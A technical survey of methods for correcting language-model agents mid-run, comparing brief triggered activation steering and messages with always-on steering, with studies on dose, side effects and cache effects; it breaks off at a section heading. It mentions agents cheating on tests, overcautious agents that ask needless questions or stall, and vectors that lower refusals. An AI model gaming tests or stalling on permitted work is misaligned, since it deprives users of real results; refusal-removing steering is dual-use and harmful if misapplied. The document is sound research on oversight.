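# Correcting language-model agents during a run: brief triggered interventions compared with continuous activation steering

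## How a language-model agent runs and where a correction can enter

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop. It calls tools such as a shell or a file editor, receives their results, and continues until it declares the task finished. Programmers use agents to fix bugs and write code, and a single run can take dozens or hundreds of tool calls. Common failures in long runs include repeating the same few steps without progress, asking the user needless questions, and cheating on the tests that measure the agent's work. Restarting loses the run's progress, and retraining the model is slow, so researchers look for ways to correct an agent while it is working.

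One approach, activation steering, adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state at every token the agent generates, regardless of what the agent is doing. The alternative is to wait for a sign of trouble, intervene once or for a few tokens, and then leave the agent alone. Comparing the two is difficult because most methods combine several largely independent decisions. A single small run is enough to distinguish these decisions.

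### One run, and how it gets stuck

The model in an agent only turns text into more text. The software around it, called the scaffold, supplies the prompt, runs the tools and enforces budgets. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes the cycle for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The scaffold sends the model a prompt, and the model replies with either a final message or a tool request. If it requests a tool, the scaffold runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

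Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives the example of an agent asked to "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The agent runs the test suite, and three tests fail. It reads the source file and the test file, edits the source file, and runs the tests again. All three pass. The agent then writes a short message that contains no tool call, and the loop ends. The trajectory is the full record of the run, including its messages, reasoning, tool calls and results.

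In that design, the agent ends the run by replying without a tool call. Other scaffolds require it to call a "finish" or "submit" tool. If the agent doesn't end the run, the run continues until it reaches a limit on turns or spending. Anthropic's toolkit sets neither limit by default.

Suppose the same agent goes wrong after its third turn. The tests pass, but instead of finishing, it reopens the file to check the edit, then runs the tests again, and they still pass. It views the file again, with a slightly different remark about making sure, and reruns the tests. It repeats this cycle until the budget runs out, without ever submitting the fix, which was correct all along.

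In *Tool-Entropy Collapse*, Vicentino (2026) calls this failure wandering. The open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B failed 59 of 99 runs on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software issues, and 20 of those failures (34%, with a confidence interval from 22% to 46%) were wandering. In a forum post under the name caiovicentino, the same researcher adds that 95% of the wandering runs had produced a patch, and that the agents cycled through the same tools while varying their wording. This is a concrete example of the failure, but the evidence is thin. It comes from twenty runs and one independent author, and the forum's moderators rejected the post under their rules on AI-written text.

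A simple rule can also easily miss the loop. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counts a repetition when an agent calls the same tool with exactly the same arguments on three or more consecutive turns, which happened in 12.4% of one model's samples. An agent that alternates between test and view calls never meets that condition, because no call matches the one before it. *Wink* (2026), which covers misbehaving coding agents, describes infinite loops more broadly, including cycles of repetitive actions with little or no progress. Tool-use entropy, a measure of how varied the recent calls are, is one way to make that broader description computable.

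### What happens inside the model

The scaffold handles text, but the model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the model carries a long list of numbers through a stack of layers. This vector is the residual stream, written h. In GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019, it has 1,600 entries. Each layer computes something from h and adds the result back in. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write the two additions for the token at position i as follows:

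h̃ᵢ = hᵢ + Attn(h₁, …, hᵢ)

new hᵢ = h̃ᵢ + MLP(h̃ᵢ)

The first step, attention, is the only place where information moves between tokens. It multiplies each token's h by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update token i, the model scores that token's query against the keys of all tokens up to and including i, turns the scores into weights, and takes the weighted average of the corresponding values. The second step, the MLP, is a small network that processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token. The software uses these to pick a token, appends it, and repeats the process.

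Tokens cannot attend to later tokens, so the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as new ones arrive. Inference software therefore stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. This saves an agent a lot of computation, because its prompt grows with every tool result while the beginning stays the same. Bolin notes that in Codex the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. *Inside the Codex Agent Loop* (2026), a developer's blog post, explains that OpenAI's servers reuse the stored keys and values for that prefix.

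Steering at one token can affect later tokens through the cache. For example, altering h for one token at layer 15 changes the keys and values that every higher layer computes for that token, and these go into the cache. Later tokens attend to the altered entries even if no one steers the model again. If the server drops the cache and recomputes the conversation from the text without steering, the altered entries are lost, but the text the agent wrote under their influence remains.

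### How to build a steering vector

*From Weights to Activations*, a review by Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), describes three ways to change a model's behaviour after its original training: fine-tuning changes the weights, prompting changes the input, and steering changes the activations computed during a run. Steering relies on the finding that many high-level properties, such as sentiment or truthfulness, correspond at least roughly to directions in activation space. This correspondence need not be exact or universal, as long as pushing the activations along a direction has a predictable effect.

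The simplest way to find such a direction is to subtract the activations for one prompt from those for another. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced activation addition, which needs only one pair of prompts. They ran a model on the words "Love" and "Hate" separately, recorded the activations at a chosen layer, and subtracted those for "Hate" from those for "Love". They multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added it to the model's activations while it processed another prompt. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, and the steered model continued with a declaration of love. They added the vector at only some token positions, so one of the field's founding methods was already a brief intervention.

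A single pair of prompts gives a noisy vector. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs instead. Each pair consists of the same two-choice question with a different answer letter at the end, one letter showing the behaviour and the other its opposite. One such question asks the model whether it consents to developers changing how it speaks. The vector is the average difference at the answer letter:

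v = mean of h over the positive examples − mean of h over the negative examples

Because the two versions of a question differ in one token, most of what is unrelated to the behaviour cancels out. Panickssery and colleagues then added v at every token after the user's prompt. On Llama 2 13B Chat, with 50 held-out questions per behaviour, the average probability of the "corrigible" answer (the one that accepts correction by humans) rose from 0.57 to 0.83 when they added the vector and fell to 0.45 when they subtracted it. The same method barely changed the average probability of the sycophantic answer, which was 0.63 without steering, 0.60 with its vector added and 0.56 with it subtracted.

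How well a steering vector works depends heavily on which activations it is built from. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) varied only the source text and the token positions read, keeping the rest of the procedure fixed. Across three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, vectors taken from the last token of a prompt requesting the behaviour, before any answer was generated, succeeded 48% of the time on average, compared with 20% for vectors averaged over finished answers that displayed the behaviour. Activations from just before a model acts appear to make better steering vectors.

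This suggests a way to find a candidate "submit now" direction for the looping agent. One would collect trajectories in which the tests have just passed and read h at the last token before the next tool call. The direction is the mean of h over the cases where the agent goes on to submit, minus the mean over the cases where it reruns the tests. Whether this direction would make an agent submit has to be tested, because results from chat models don't settle it.

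### The switch in the formula

With a vector in hand, one line covers nearly all the steering methods that matter here:

h ← h + m·α·v

The model applies this update at a chosen layer, once per token. The vector v sets the direction of the push, and the number α, called the dose, sets its size. The switch m is 1 at tokens that receive the push and 0 at all others.

Always-on steering, such as contrastive activation addition, sets m to 1 at every generated token, which can damage fluency and accuracy. A brief intervention sets m to 1 over a short span and to 0 afterwards. In Zhu and Zhu's Prefix Steering, the span starts at the final token of the prompt and sometimes covers only that token. A gate is a rule that computes m during the run. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, write the gated update as h ← h + α·g(h)·v, where g is a function of the current activations h. Fixing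 g at 1 gives constant steering. One of the gates they build on, CAST, compares h with a threshold and returns 0 or 1. Another, DSAS, uses the output of a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. In DSAS, g can take any value between 0 and 1, so the gate can reduce the strength of the steering as well as turn it on or off.

Always-on steering applies the vector to many more tokens than a brief gated intervention does. Suppose each turn of the looping agent is 200 tokens long and the loop becomes visible at the start of turn 8. By then, always-on steering has added the vector 1,400 times, including during the first few turns, when nothing was wrong. A brief gated intervention might set m to 1 only for the first ten tokens of turn 8.

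A fair test of timing must therefore vary only m. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) compares methods that use the same direction, layer and per-token strength and differ only in when they apply the vector. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) sets m at random for each token. Random switching is a useful control for any gate that chooses when to steer, because part of the gate's apparent benefit could come simply from steering less often.

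### Duration, gate and form

A "brief triggered intervention" involves three separate choices: how long the correction lasts, what the gate reads, and whether the correction changes activations or adds text to the conversation. Almost any combination of these can be applied to an agent running in a loop.

| How long | What the gate reads | Form | Applied to the looping agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run | Nothing | Activations | Add the "submit now" vector at every token from the first turn |
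| Whole run | Nothing | Message | Put "submit once the tests pass" in the system prompt |
| While a condition holds | Activations | Activations | Add the vector at each token where a probe detects the stuck state |
| Ten tokens | Activations | Activations | Add the vector for ten tokens when the probe first fires, then stop |
| Once | Activations | Message | When the probe fires, append a note that the tests already pass |
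| Ten tokens | Tool calls | Activations | After two test-view cycles, add the vector for ten tokens |
| Once | Tool calls | Message | After two test-view cycles, append the note |

An internal gate reads activations, while a behavioural gate reads only observable conduct, such as tool calls or text. The type of gate does not determine how long an intervention lasts. CAST, for example, checks its condition at each token, so if the condition holds for a thousand tokens, the steering continues for all of them.

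The less obvious pairings also exist. *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback* (2026) describes TACT, which finds activation directions for overthinking and overacting in coding agents and intervenes on the activations during the task. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) also uses a probe on hidden states, but it aborts the run when failure is likely instead of steering the activations or sending a message. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) uses plain text as the trigger and applies a vector at the "###" token that opens a heading in the model's output.

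A correction that combines a behavioural gate with a message does not use the model's internals. LivePlan, described by Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, applies fixed rules to the agent's sequence of actions to detect problems such as repeated cycles of several steps (for example, test-view-test-view). When it detects such a cycle, it sends the agent a stock message with the name of the repeated action, a note that "the observation has likely not changed", and a request for a better next step. For the more serious problems, LivePlan also blocks the pending action.

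Activation steering stops when m returns to 0, and only its earlier effects remain. A message delivered once stays in the prompt, and the model processes it again, or reuses its cached state, at every later step until the scaffold shortens the conversation. Studies that compare one message with one injection are therefore comparing interventions that differ in duration as well as form.

The form of the correction also determines who can apply it. Adding a vector requires access to the model's activations. The developer of an open-weight model has that access, but customers of commercial models usually don't. As Bolin notes, most agents reach their model through an interface that accepts and returns text. Appending a message through such an interface requires no special access, and Codex does this when, for example, the working directory changes during a conversation.

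The parts of a correction can be combined freely, but swapping one for another can change the effect. *Modality Matters* (2026) tested two corrections on the 20 wandering Qwen runs: a single new user message and an injection into the activations at layer 11. More of the agents finished after the message, while the injection made no detectable difference. The vector, layer or dose may explain the injection's result, so that result alone wouldn't show that brief corrections don't help a wandering agent.

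## What always-on steering does to an agent

Activation steering can fail simply because the vector is added at the wrong strength. Researchers usually choose the strength in single-turn chat, trying several on short questions and keeping one that changes the answers without garbling them. Conditions are different in an agent. The prompt contains tool descriptions, format rules and old tool results, so the activations are already different before the vector is added. Always-on steering also adds the vector at thousands of tokens instead of a few hundred. The output often has to be a tool call that the scaffold can parse, so a formatting error that a chat user would overlook can make the agent lose a turn.

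### The right dose moves

Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, measured how much the right steering strength changes between chat and an agent. Pinto tested six open-weight models of 3 to 12 billion parameters, using vectors that make a model refuse more or fewer requests. Each model received 200 identically worded requests twice, once as a plain chat turn and once inside a ReAct scaffold, a common format in which the model writes a thought, calls a tool and reads the result. The tools were dummies with fixed replies. The scaffold made the prompt three to five times as long. Pinto added the vector at every token, including prompt tokens.

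In each setting Pinto raised the dose through at least five values and fitted an S-shaped curve to the rate of refusals, much as a pharmacologist does with a drug. Two terms come from pharmacology as well. Potency concerns how much of the dose it takes to get an effect. Pinto reads it from the curve's midpoint m, the dose that produces half the maximum effect, and defines the potency shift as

dEC₅₀ = m(agent) − m(chat)

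Efficacy concerns what the dose achieves once it is high enough, and in particular whether the output is still coherent. Units of dose differ between models, so the last column of this table is the one to compare:

| Model | Aim of the vector | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint in the agent | Agent dose relative to chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | More refusals | 4.84 | 5.85 | 121% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | More refusals | 17.8 | 17.5 | 99% |
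| OLMo-2-7B | Fewer refusals | 17.9 | 12.4 | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | More refusals | 33.0 | 20.6 | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | More refusals | 2,320 | 1,434 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fewer refusals | 17.0 | 6.2 | 36% |

A dose set in chat would be somewhat weak for the Llama agent and almost three times too strong for the Qwen2.5-7B agent with the vector against refusals. (Two more cases, one of them the only one for the sixth model, Starling-7B, failed the study's validity checks.)

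The first version of the study, from July 2026, had summed up each model in a single number, the gain:

T = effect in the agent / effect in chat

Pinto originally measured T at one dose per model and found that some models were amplifiers (T above 1) and others attenuators (T below 1). The current version recomputes T over the whole range of doses, and T falls on both sides of 1 in all five cases that Pinto could score. For Qwen2.5-7B with the vector for more refusals, T falls from 10.05 to 0.835 as the dose increases. At a low dose, the agent's curve has begun to rise while the chat curve is still flat, so T, the ratio of the agent curve to the chat curve, is large. At a high dose, both curves have levelled off and T settles near 1. In Llama the order is reversed, and T rises from 0.067 to 1.108.

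Testing at a single dose can therefore miss the shift. T is 1.002 for Llama at a dose of 9 and 1.040 for Qwen2.5-7B at a dose of 53. Those two results alone would suggest that steering carries over unchanged in both models, but one model needs more steering in the agent and the other needs much less.

A model's breakdown can also look like a shift in potency. In one case that Pinto rejected, OLMo-2-7B with the vector for more refusals, the effect in the agent was close to its maximum at a dose of 30, but only 23% of the outputs were coherent. At 43 the effect was gone and 1% were coherent. The fitted curve put the midpoint between those doses, after coherence had collapsed, and so produced the largest upward shift in the study.

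It is unclear why the midpoints move. In the agent, h was 9 to 14% shorter at the steered layer, so a fixed push was relatively larger. That is consistent with the models that needed a lower dose in the agent, but Llama needed a higher one. Before running Gemma, Pinto registered a prediction that it would also need a higher dose in the agent, but it needed a 38% lower one.

The evidence that shifts go in both directions is weaker than the evidence that shifts occur. Llama is the only model that moved upward, and its interval includes zero once Pinto drops the highest doses. The chat prompt also contained a sentence encouraging compliance that the agent's prompt lacked, so the scaffold isn't the only difference between the two settings. Refusal was the only behaviour tested, and Pinto is an independent researcher who left most of the experimental work to an automated research loop. Still,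 these results give no formula for converting a chat dose into an agent dose, so one has to sweep the dose in the agent itself.

### What the push costs elsewhere

Even at a well-chosen strength, always-on steering changes h at tokens unrelated to the target behaviour. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) measured the side effects of contrastive activation addition, the averaging method behind Panickssery and colleagues' Llama 2 vectors. The experiments covered four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, seven behaviours such as sycophancy and refusal, and both directions of steering, for 56 combinations in total.

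For each combination Raj first chose the layer at which the vector moved the behaviour most. He then chose the dose with the largest behavioural gain among those that met a condition:

lower bound of the accuracy change ≥ −ε, on each of three benchmarks

The benchmarks test academic knowledge, school science and common sense. The bound is the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. ε is the largest acceptable loss, set at 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj then fixed the layer and dose and tested them on new questions.

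With a budget of 1 point, the best permitted dose was zero in 32 of the 56 combinations. Among the other 24 combinations, 23 still changed the behaviour on new questions, but only 9 (37.5%) also stayed within the budget. With 3 points, 40 of 55 nonzero settings passed both tests (72.7%), and with 5 points, 43 of 56 did (76.8%). Settings that failed usually did so because they exceeded the budget. Random directions of the same length produced almost no gain, so the behavioural effect depends on the vectors' specific directions.

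The result at 1 point looks worse than it is. If steering flips the outcome on 8% of 1,500 questions, half of them for the better, average accuracy doesn't change, but the lower bound on the change is more than a point below zero, so the setting fails. Raj acknowledges that this kind of uncertainty may explain some of the failures.

The results on tests outside the budget are more worrying for agents, because the three protected benchmarks are all multiple-choice and an agent's work looks more like multi-step mathematics problems. At the settings chosen under the 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems of that kind, fell by 10.24 points on average. Each of the 56 settings was tested on only 64 problems, and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 settings, so the average is more reliable than any single figure. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model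 predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.6%, with larger increases where the push was large relative to h.

Raj did not test agents, but a small loss per step can add up over a long run. If each step of a 30-step task succeeds 99% of the time, all 30 succeed in 74% of runs. At 98% per step, this falls to 55%. Real agents can notice and repair some mistakes, so this arithmetic overstates the damage, though the same steered model makes the repairs.

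Steering also caused problems in free-form writing. It changed sycophancy as intended. On a scale from 0 to 4, an AI judge's score was 1.35 when Raj subtracted the vector, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when he added it. But steering hallucination in either direction raised its score slightly. In 12 of 288 sets of matched answers, all from Llama 3.1, at least one answer was still unfinished at the 4,096-token limit, a failure that would also prevent an agent from submitting its work.

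### Steered states pile up in the cache

These tests cover single answers. An agent keeps its own earlier output in view, and with it the effects of earlier steering.

Steering the activations at one token alters the keys and values cached for it, and under always-on steering these altered entries accumulate. Each new token is steered at full strength and also attends to the altered entries of the generated tokens before it. By turn 20, the cache holds thousands of these entries.

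A rough formula shows how the total grows. If a share s of the attention weight falls on steered tokens, and W is the matrix that turns h into values, then the extra push that arrives through attention is about

s·α·Wv

This holds the attention weights fixed and ignores the model's normalisation steps. At the start of the first reply, s is close to zero. It grows as the agent's own text fills the context, so the total push increases even though α stays constant. Tool results slow this growth because the scaffold inserts them and the vector doesn't reach them directly. If the steering also covers the prompt, s starts near 1 and this growth largely disappears.

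Pinto, Kang and colleagues, in *Prompt-Activation Duality* (2026), attribute the loss of coherence in long steered conversations to this contamination of the cache, and propose attention-level interventions as the remedy.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) has the best figures on how steering holds up over many turns. They ran Qwen3-8B through 20-turn conversations, 30 per method, with vectors meant to bring a concept such as islands or pharmaceutical regulation into every reply. They tuned each method's dose on the first turn and kept the steered cache throughout. With contrastive activation addition, the share of fluent replies fell from 65% in the first three turns to 13% in the last three, while the share that mentioned the concept went from 51% to 50%. The share that were fluent and mentioned the concept fell from 36% to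 10%. Without steering, every reply in the first and last three turns was fluent, so the length of the conversation alone didn't cause the decline.

The failures were repetition loops, so continuous steering meant to stop an agent from looping can also cause looping.

It is harder to tell whether the cache is responsible. Once a steered model has written a few repetitive replies, they stay in its context and make further repetition more likely, even if the cached keys and values are unaffected by steering. To separate the two causes, Xenos and colleagues would have needed a run that kept the steered text but recomputed its keys and values without the vector, and they didn't include one.

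Switching off the cache would not alone remove the steering from past tokens. Pinto's agents recompute the whole conversation at every turn, but with the vector added again at every position. If the steering stays the same from turn to turn, this produces the same keys and values that a correct cache would have stored. Pinto directly compared cached and recomputed runs, with 7,400 runs on each side, but the two sides contained 199 and 200 distinct requests. His preset rules required an exact match, so he left the main questions unscored.

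Another experiment, in *Knowledge Packs* (2026), suggests that keys are the more fragile part of the cache. It edits stored entries directly, whereas ordinary steering of the residual stream shifts both keys and values. Changing the keys at a strength of 1.0 cut coherence, measured as the share of syntactically valid outputs, to 27%. Changing only the values could improve the quality of generated code with coherence still at 100%. Keys determine where later tokens attend, so damaging them plausibly disrupts the lookup itself. Stronger value edits also reduced coherence, which fell to 20% for Qwen at a strength of 3.0, on a test of just 15 coding tasks.

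### Fewer questions, then no tool calls

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) provides direct evidence from agents. Yap tested Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. The model ran 50 scenarios under each of 36 conditions, for a total of 1,800 runs. Each run lasted up to five turns, and the model had tools for running code, searching the web, handling files and asking the user questions. The tools returned replies prepared in advance.

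Yap looked for five traits: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, willingness to take risks, and deference to the user. He built the vectors with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites h as a combination of a few active features out of thousands. He trained a probe on these features to distinguish prompts that call for a lot of a trait from prompts that call for little, then translated the probe's weights back into a direction for h. In the main tests, he added this direction at every token, including those in the prompt.

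Without steering, the agent was timid. Questions to the user made up 78% of its tool calls, and in 38% of scenarios it called no tool at all. The autonomy vector changed this, up to a point:

| Dose | Questions to the user per scenario | Other tool calls per scenario | Scenarios without any tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 0.30 | 38% |
| 1 | 1.46 | 0.88 | 22% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 2.10 | 30% |
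| 3 | 0.02 | 1.92 | 36% |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |

At a dose of 2, the agent nearly stopped asking questions and did seven times as much on its own. At 5 it did nothing, so it asked no questions either. Someone who counted only questions would have chosen 5 as the best dose. This is another form of Pinto's distinction between potency and efficacy.

The effect of the tool-use vector reversed at the highest dose. The share of scenarios without tool calls rose from 38% to 52% at a dose of 1 and 58% at a dose of 2, then fell to 26% at a dose of 3. At that dose the agent made about four calls per scenario, and 88% of them were web searches. Steering also changed deference, but only usefully within a narrow range. At a dose of 2 the agent acted more and asked less, but at 3 it stopped calling tools altogether. Steering did not usefully change persistence or risk-taking. Their vectors suppressed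 questions without replacing them with other actions, and the best setting for risk-taking left 70% of scenarios without a tool call.

A direction can predict a behaviour well and still be useless for changing it. Steering failed for risk even though the risk probe was as accurate as the tool-use probe at the same layer, and the two vectors were about equally long.

The vectors also didn't isolate the traits they were named after. All five made the agent act more independently, and the persistence and risk vectors changed how often it asked questions more than they changed the traits they targeted. Yap concludes that one axis dominates, running from deferring to acting. Some of the overlap comes from the scoring, because autonomy and deference both depend on whether the agent asked the user anything. The effect sizes are also imprecise, because each condition had only fifty scenarios. Even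 so, if an agent asks needless questions, constantly steering it against asking may also make it bolder when it should check.

*Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* found that steering was similarly indiscriminate in the opposite direction. Adding its vector strongly reduced tool calls in all five models tested, and removing that direction from the activations raised them above normal. On tasks where the user's request leaves out details, adding the vector suppressed needed calls as well as needless ones, so the models recovered far fewer of the missing details.

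In one of Yap's controls, adding the autonomy vector only at generated tokens, at doses of 1 and 2, had no detectable effect, and the share of scenarios without tool calls stayed at 38%. Adding it only at prompt tokens worked, but less well than steering both. Yap infers that whether this model asks or acts is determined before it starts generating text. The finding may not hold for ordinary transformers, because three out of four layers in this model carry a running summary of the text instead of a key-value cache. But it fits with Prefix Steering, which starts at the last token of the prompt.

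### Where sustained steering works

Some corrections, such as a tone, a topic or a refusal to cheat, should hold for the whole run, and for these a constant vector can work better than prompting. In the 20-turn conversations, Xenos and colleagues also tested a cleaner vector they built by comparing a concept with the average of many concepts instead of a single opposite. They then kept only the components along which the target varies more than the others do, which removes incidental differences in subject or style. With this vector, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 93% at the start to 80% at the end, compared with a fall from 91% to 71% for an instruction in the system prompt. Much of the damage blamed on constant steering may therefore come from poor vectors. Even so, fluency fell from 98% to 83%, and the researchers suggest letting the steering strength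 decay in longer conversations.

The strongest case in agents is *Neural Procedural Memory* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which stores lessons from earlier runs as vectors instead of text. The system records a model's activations over 16 attempts at each training task. It stores the differences in activations between successful and failed runs, and between useful and bad steps within a failed run (a bad step is a repeated command or one that the environment rejects). For a new task, it retrieves the eight most similar old tasks and extracts the main direction from their stored differences.

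The system then adds the vector in three neighbouring layers at every token the agent generates. It doesn't steer the prompt, and it has no gate to limit steering to moments when the agent is in trouble. This is always-on steering in the strict sense, but with two safeguards that plain contrastive activation addition lacks. The vector fits the task, and the system uses the largest candidate strength that keeps the steered next-token probabilities within a set distance (a Kullback–Leibler divergence) of the unsteered ones. In the published timings, the search for this strength is a separate phase and generation involves only plain vector addition, which suggests that the strength doesn't change from token to token.

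Zhao and colleagues tested three models on four simulated environments: household chores, online shopping, school science experiments and a grid world. These are the average scores, out of 100:

| Method | MiniCPM3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 22.6 | 28.1 | 30.6 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 18.6 | 16.8 | 22.8 |
| Neural Procedural Memory | 28.9 | 31.4 | 36.3 |
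| Written workflows in the prompt | 32.7 | 34.2 | 37.9 |
| Neural Procedural Memory plus workflows | 34.5 | 37.6 | 41.9 |

Contrastive activation addition, which uses one fixed vector for a whole dataset, lowered the average in all three models. Mass-Mean, another fixed-vector method, raised it slightly in two models and lowered it in the third. The task-specific vectors raised it in all three, and by more. With them, Qwen3-8B's success rate on household chores rose from 39.6% to 56.7%. Written workflows did better on average than the vectors, and combining the two did best. In one chore, heating an object and putting it away, the vector built from successful and failed runs cut the run from 33 steps to 14.

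Steering only generated tokens had no effect on autonomy in Yap's 35B model, but it clearly helps here, so his null result doesn't apply to every setup. The models, layers, vectors and tasks all differ, so we can't tell from these two studies which difference matters.

The gains also don't show that the steering has to be constant. Zhao and colleagues compare their vectors with other vectors and with text, but not with the same vectors applied for only a few tokens or only after a repeated command. They list constant application among the method's limitations, because a single vector can't switch from searching for an object to placing it as the task moves on. Their contrast between useful and repeated steps would be a natural way to test triggered steering. The system already detects repeated commands when it builds its memory, and the same rule could trigger the vector during a run.

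## How steering a few tokens can change the rest of a response

Continuous steering applies the same intervention at every token, but for some behaviours the effect lasts after steering stops. For example, a model that opens its reply with "Sorry" will usually go on to refuse, even without further steering. Zhu and Zhu tested the extent of this effect with Prefix Steering, which starts at the last token of the prompt and stops after one or a few tokens.

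### One or five tokens against all of them

Zhu and Zhu tested four models (Qwen3 1.7B and 14B, OLMo 3 7B and 32B) on five tasks. Three tasks concern the whole reply: refusing harmful requests, sounding positive and being polite. The other two concern only the last line of a worked solution to a mathematics problem. One requires the final answer inside the typesetting command `\boxed{}`, and the other in plain text. For each task, Zhu and Zhu compared steering one token, steering five tokens, steering throughout the reply, giving a written instruction in the system prompt, and not intervening.

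They built the vectors by subtracting average activations at the last prompt token. For the first three tasks, they used 100 positive and 100 negative examples. For the two formats, they used the same 50 problems with and without the format instruction, so the vector is roughly the instruction's effect on the last token's activation. They applied the vectors both by plain addition and with COAST, a method that rotates the activation h to a chosen angle from the vector without changing h's length.

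They used 50 tuning examples to choose the layer and strength, picking the combination that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered model's accuracy. They measured accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test, for the first three tasks, and on the mathematics problems themselves for the format tasks.

Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the control achieved by steering the whole response, and it reduced accuracy less. Zhu and Zhu also tested progressively longer steered spans on the safety task with OLMo 3 7B. Steering the first few tokens provided most of the control, and steering more tokens added a little control but lowered accuracy further. Steering a single token more strongly partly made up for the shorter span. When the whole response was steered, increasing the strength improved safety only slightly and reduced accuracy a lot.

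Steering throughout the response still gave the strongest control in some cases. Prompting worked well for sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering gave stronger control over safety and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models already tend to box mathematical answers, so an instruction to box them is easier to follow than one to write plain text.

The format tasks are the most interesting for anyone who wants to correct an agent, because the steering affected the final line of the response even though it had stopped by the fifth token at the latest. The model could write up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning and answer. Unlike in the refusal example, where the first word of the reply already determines whether the model refuses, the first word of a mathematical solution doesn't determine the format of its last line.

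Reducing steering gradually had no consistent advantage over stopping it suddenly. On OLMo 3 7B, Zhu and Zhu tried steering strengths that decay linearly or exponentially, and two policies that recompute the strength at each token. Some of these gave more control than steering only a short prefix, but they did not consistently improve both control and accuracy.

Two features of the design probably favour the short prefix. First, the vectors come from the last prompt token, where Prefix Steering applies them, but continuous steering also applies them at generated tokens, where they were not measured. Second, the strengths tested for plain addition were 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average length of h, so the experiments would miss the best setting for continuous steering if it were, say, 0.03. The experiments therefore show that continuous steering is often unnecessary, but they are weaker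 evidence about how much worse it is when carefully tuned.

### How one steered token can stand in for a prompt

A prompt is also a brief intervention, in the sense that it comes at the start and later tokens keep attending to it. Zhu and Zhu asked when steering an existing token has the same effect on attention as adding a new prompt token.

An attention head returns a weighted average of values. Suppose the last input token t has weight a_t = 3 before normalisation, and an added prompt token p would have weight a_p = 1. Together they contribute a weight of 4 and a value that is three quarters v_t and one quarter v_p. Steering token t alone produces the same contribution if it gives that token the new weight and value

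a′ = a_t + a_p

v′ = (a_t·v_t + a_p·v_p) / (a_t + a_p)

A single vector added to h has to change both t's value and how strongly the reading token attends to t. This is possible if some direction changes the attention weight without changing the value. We can then choose a vector that sets the value and adjust it along this direction to correct the weight.

The match is exact for one attention head and one reading token. It also holds for other reading tokens whose queries differ from that token's query only in certain directions. For queries outside this set, the error grows at most in proportion to their distance from it. Adding prompt tokens or steered tokens increases the number of directions in which a query can break the match. On 100 examples with OLMo 3 7B, the errors grew with distance and with the number of tokens, as the theory predicts.

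The vector constructed in the proof changes with every prompt and context, while the experiments use averaged vectors that are the same for all inputs. The two kinds point in partly similar directions, so the theorem makes the behavioural result plausible but does not fully explain it.

### Trading positions for strength

If one token can replace many, how much harder does one have to push it? Suppose a method adds λ·r at a set of positions, where r is the steering direction, and the alternative adds β·r at only one of them. Zhu and Zhu's matching strength is

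β* = λ · (attention on all steered positions) / (attention on the chosen position)

Take λ = 0.1. A later token gives 40% of its attention to the steered positions together and 5% to the chosen one:

β* = 0.1 × 0.40 / 0.05 = 0.8

A push at a single position has to be eight times as strong to send the same amount through attention as steering all the positions. This follows from the same sum that determines build-up in the cache. Together, the positions receive 40% of the attention, so steering them all at strength 0.1 sends 0.40 × 0.1 = 0.04 units of the push through attention. A single position with 5% of the attention sends 0.05 × β, so β must be 0.8 to match.

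The formula needs several things to stay fixed. The activations of the context tokens before steering must be the same in both cases, and so must the activation of the token that reads them. The attention weights are the ones from before steering. The analysis covers one head at one layer and leaves out normalisation and positional encoding. If the push also changes how much attention the steered tokens receive, the two results differ, by an amount bounded in proportion to

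|q · W_K r| / √d

where q is the reading token's query, W_K is the matrix that turns h into keys, and d is the length of a key.

Zhu and Zhu tested the prediction on OLMo 3 7B by comparing a push of 0.1 at 128 positions with single pushes of various strengths. Across 100 harmful requests, β* gave the smallest average difference in attention output of the strengths they tried.

β* is unsuitable for setting the steering strength. Because attention changes from token to token, no single strength can match continuous steering for the whole reply. For example, a later token might give 60% of its attention to steered positions and only 1% to the last prompt token, which makes β* 6. The formula also leaves out what continuous steering adds directly to each new token. An exact match would also reproduce the damage continuous steering does along with the control it provides, which is one reason Zhu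 and Zhu chose their strengths by testing.

### How hard one position can be pushed

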